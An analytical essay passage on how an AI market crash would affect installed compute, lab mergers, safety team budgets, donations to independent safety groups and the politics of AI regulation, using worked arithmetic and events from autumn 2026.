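A fall in spending doesn't remove the chips that companies already have. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Call this year's additions 100 units. Last year's were then 40, the year before's were 16, and so on. If every chip still works, the installed total is

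100 + 40 + 16 + ... = 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 167 units.

| Next year's additions | Compared with this year | Growth in installed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5 times | 150% |
| 100 | The same | 60% |
| 50 | Half | 30% |
| 20 | A fifth | 12% |

Even if additions of AI compute fell by half, the world would have 30% more of it a year later. That is between the earlier no-growth case, which lengthened the takeoff period by about 14 months, and the twofold case, which lengthened it by about 4.5 months.

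A long bust is different because chips wear out or become too expensive to run. Suppose every chip lasts three years and owners keep adding 50 units of compute a year. Installed compute then grows by 22% in the first year and 5% in the second, but shrinks by 25% in the third, when the many chips bought just before the bust reach the end of their lives. Owners could reduce that drop by running old chips for longer. Still, the effect on AI progress would depend more on how long the bust lasted than on how sharply it began.

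Frontier labs' capacity could grow faster or slower than the world's as a whole. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI expects its capacity to grow from 1.9 gigawatts in 2025 to the "low double digits" in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts and the company gets half of the planned increase, it will still have about 7 gigawatts, more than 3.5 times as much as in 2025.

### Cheap compute and takeovers

Chips become cheaper to rent when there are too few customers for them. A commenter on the essay *We’re not prepared for an AI market crash* argues that a slowdown would mainly hurt cloud companies. Labs can cut their research spending quickly, but a data center needs years of use to recover its cost. If a lab's compute budget fell by 40% and rental prices fell by half, the lab could rent 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2 times as much compute as before.

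This would also help safety researchers outside the labs, who often can't afford large experiments. But the essay warns that other researchers, without pressure to release products, might use cheap chips to look for new designs that need less compute and data. Such a breakthrough could bring dangerous capabilities closer. There was no sign of cheap compute in autumn 2026, when CoreWeave's rents for older chips were rising.

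A bust could also reduce the number of labs. Readers of the essay expect large technology companies to buy the ones that fail, with Microsoft a natural buyer for OpenAI. In Gan's model, fewer racing labs would mean less risk. A buyer with plenty of cash also has less reason to rush a release. However, the buyer also gets the failed lab's chips and researchers, so a takeover removes a competitor but not much capability. A merged company might also decide that it doesn't need two safety teams.

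### Safety budgets after a crash

If a lab cuts its R&D budget by 30% and keeps safety at 6% of it, safety spending also falls by 30%. To keep safety spending unchanged, the lab would have to raise its share to 8.6% while cutting the rest of R&D. Tsoy's model suggests the lab would give priority to work that keeps customers satisfied. Research on catastrophic risks brings in little revenue, so it seems more likely to be cut, though this is an inference rather than an observed pattern.

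A continued boom would not guarantee stable safety teams, since most of the known disruption to them happened while money was plentiful. The resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic came in February 2026, and the disputed change to OpenAI's preparedness team came in July. On October 9, three days after the Nasdaq's record, CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the researchers' claim that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns. During the boom, Amazon also cut jobs in the team behind its top AI models, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026).

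A crash could also reduce donations to independent safety groups just when labs are cutting their own budgets, because some large donors to AI safety hold shares in AI companies. METR, for example, depends on donations and accepts no payment from the labs, although they give it free access to their models.

Suppose a foundation has $10 billion, with 60% in AI shares, and gives away 5% a year. In a crash, its AI shares fall by half and its other investments by 20%. That leaves $6.2 billion and cuts its yearly giving from $500 million to $310 million. If dangerous AI was 60 months away before the crash, the foundation would now need 60 ÷ 0.62 = 97 months to fund the work it could have funded in those 60. If the crash delayed dangerous AI by two years, the foundation would have only 84 months.

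The foundation could avoid the cut by giving away 8.1% a year, but it would run down its savings sooner. It might prefer to hold AI shares, because they make it richest when AI is advancing fastest and safety work is most urgent. Holding them works badly if share prices fall while AI keeps advancing, as happened in autumn 2026. There is no good public data yet on how donations changed afterwards.

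### Whether a crash would help regulation

*We’re not prepared for an AI market crash*, written when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion, presents a crash as an opportunity. It predicts that a crash would leave AI companies short of money and distracted, turn journalists against them, and anger the public about the waste. Opponents could then push through restrictions that the companies would have defeated in good times. The essay argues that working with labs and governments from the inside is already failing, citing the end of OpenAI's superalignment team, to which the company had pledged 20% of its compute.

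The author accepts that people would ridicule warnings about powerful AI after a crash. The campaign would therefore have to come from groups with other complaints, such as artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and families harmed by deepfakes. Their demands could slow labs as a side effect, for example by limiting training data. But laws written to address those complaints might leave out the tests and controls that matter for catastrophic risk.

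One skeptical reader doubts a bust would cause much public anger, because AI companies probably won't fail at the same time, people will keep using AI, and investors are used to losing money. That reader still put the chance of a cascading crash at 25%.

The opposite worry, which Leicht sets out in *Bubble Politics*, is that a crash would discredit the people who warned about AI. Many AI policy experts earned their reputations by correctly predicting faster progress than others expected. Politicians who hear that a bubble has burst may conclude that the experts were wrong, even if the technology is still advancing. Leicht thinks policies against catastrophic risks would also lose credibility, because the case for them often rests on a belief in fast progress. He expects populist attacks on AI to gain support at the same time.

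Leicht is confident that AI progress would continue after a crash, because companies have already committed most of the money for the next few years of compute. He advises advocates to say little after a crash and come back when the debate picks up again. This advice fits poorly with his forecast, because if AI keeps advancing, a lab could develop a dangerous capability during a year of silence.

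Both sides would probably accept that the reason for a crash matters. If AI stopped improving, warnings would look foolish, but there would be more time for safety work. If investors had paid too much for companies whose models were still getting better, advocates would gain less time, but they could more easily defend their warnings by pointing to the models.

Autumn 2026 was closer to the second case and gives both sides limited support. Voters backed limits on data centers on November 3, two days before the worst day for AI shares. The essay and Leicht were right that hostility to AI companies could become a political force, but this happened without a crash first. The fall on November 5 was partly a reaction to the election, so there is clearer evidence that politics hurt the market than that the market changed politics. Voters were also mostly concerned about data centers, which fits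 the essay's prediction that restrictions would come from people with other complaints.

Warnings about AI don't seem to have lost their audience immediately. Chan and Huamani took the possibility of AI escaping human control seriously in their report on METR's findings, but it came out on the day of the crash, too early to show how opinion changed afterwards. Leicht's claim about committed money has more support, since forecasts of hyperscaler spending rose during the sell-off.

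Neither theory has been properly tested, because the largest companies are still building and the leading models are still improving. The first useful evidence would come from comparing safety budgets, donations and new AI laws in the year before October 2026 with those in the year after.
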